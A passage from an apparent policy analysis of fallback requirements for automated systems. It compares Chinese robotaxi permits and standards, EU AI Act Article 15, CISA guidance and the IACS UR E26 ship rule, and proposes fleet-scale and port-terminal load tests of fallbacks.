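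In October the carmaker Xpeng announced that it had received a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes this as the final major test before approval for commercial service. A Volkswagen joint venture also received a licence to test Level 3 cars in Hefei.

Apollo Go's own return was more cautious. When its cars reappeared in Wuhan in August, they kept to outlying districts with simpler roads, and by September the company had still not published the details of its repairs, FintecDaily reports. The regulators may have seen evidence in private, but without a published account, other operators cannot learn from the repairs and the public cannot tell whether the new permits depended on a better fallback.

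A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, could clarify the legal basis for another suspension. It would let authorities order manufacturers to stop using an automated driving system that presents a road safety risk, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. A suspension protects the public, but everyone who depends on the service loses it at the same time. A port under a similar law would need a fallback that could last for months.

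### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this but does not require them.

The obligation does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the original deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III.

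Many port systems may not be covered even then. The critical-infrastructure entry in Annex III covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it does not name ports. A program that decides where to stack containers is also unlikely to count as a safety component. A crane controller might fall under separate rules for AI in regulated products such as machinery. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, written before the law was adopted, gives August 2028 as the start date for those rules, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that some high-risk rules wait until that year.

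Article 15 also applies to each system separately, so a supplier could meet it with a backup service that works well for one terminal but fails when fifty switch to it.

### Guidance from CISA and the rule for ships

The US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. This guidance on AI in industrial control recommends human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms that let operations continue when the AI fails, and warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need in an outage. The advice is sound, but it is voluntary and doesn't specify how much work a fallback must handle.

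Ships have a more concrete rule in UR E26, a cyber-resilience requirement from IACS, the association of the classification societies that inspect and certify most of the world's merchant ships. It applies to ships contracted for construction since 1 July 2024. The local backup controls needed for safety must be independent of the main control system, and a system disabled by a cyber incident must fall back to a minimal risk condition. The ship must also be able to restore its systems from backups.

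The shipyard has to demonstrate that the local controls work with their network connections to other systems unplugged. This is a real test of a fallback, and ports could copy it almost unchanged. But it takes place on one ship, before the ship enters service, with a crew that knows what is coming, so it doesn't show what would happen if thirty ships lost their systems outside one harbour on the same night.

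| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of a fallback | Test under load |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Final, mandatory from July 2027 | Minimal-risk manoeuvres and, in the draft, local control when communications fail | Vehicle tests, with no fleet test in the published summaries |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to Annex III systems from December 2027 | Resilience, which backup plans may provide | None |
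| CISA and partners | Voluntary guidance | Human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms | No set workload |
| IACS UR E26 | Applies to ships contracted since July 2024 | Independent local control, a minimal risk condition and restorable backups | Unplugged test, one ship at a time |

### What a test under load would involve

None of the four rules clearly requires an operator to show that its fallback works when many sites or vehicles need it at once. Insurance Journal reports that Koopman and Cummings have proposed a similar requirement for robotaxis, under which operators would need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to ensure they can deal with large-scale failures. Koopman wants proof that a fleet could handle an earthquake.

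A fleet operator can do much of this in simulation, by replaying a power cut with every car's requests and the real number of staff on duty. For slow vehicles such as those in a port yard, ISO 7856 (ISO, 2025) specifies performance requirements and test procedures for remote support. An operator could start with these and raise the number of simultaneous requests until the queue starts to grow.

A terminal can test its fallback by disconnecting its control system for eight hours on a busy day and counting how many containers staff move by hand. If the terminal in the backlog example works around the clock, it would fall 20 containers behind during the test and catch up within a day of reconnecting. Two neighbouring terminals should sometimes run the test together, because they can't find out from separate tests whether both are counting on the same crane drivers.
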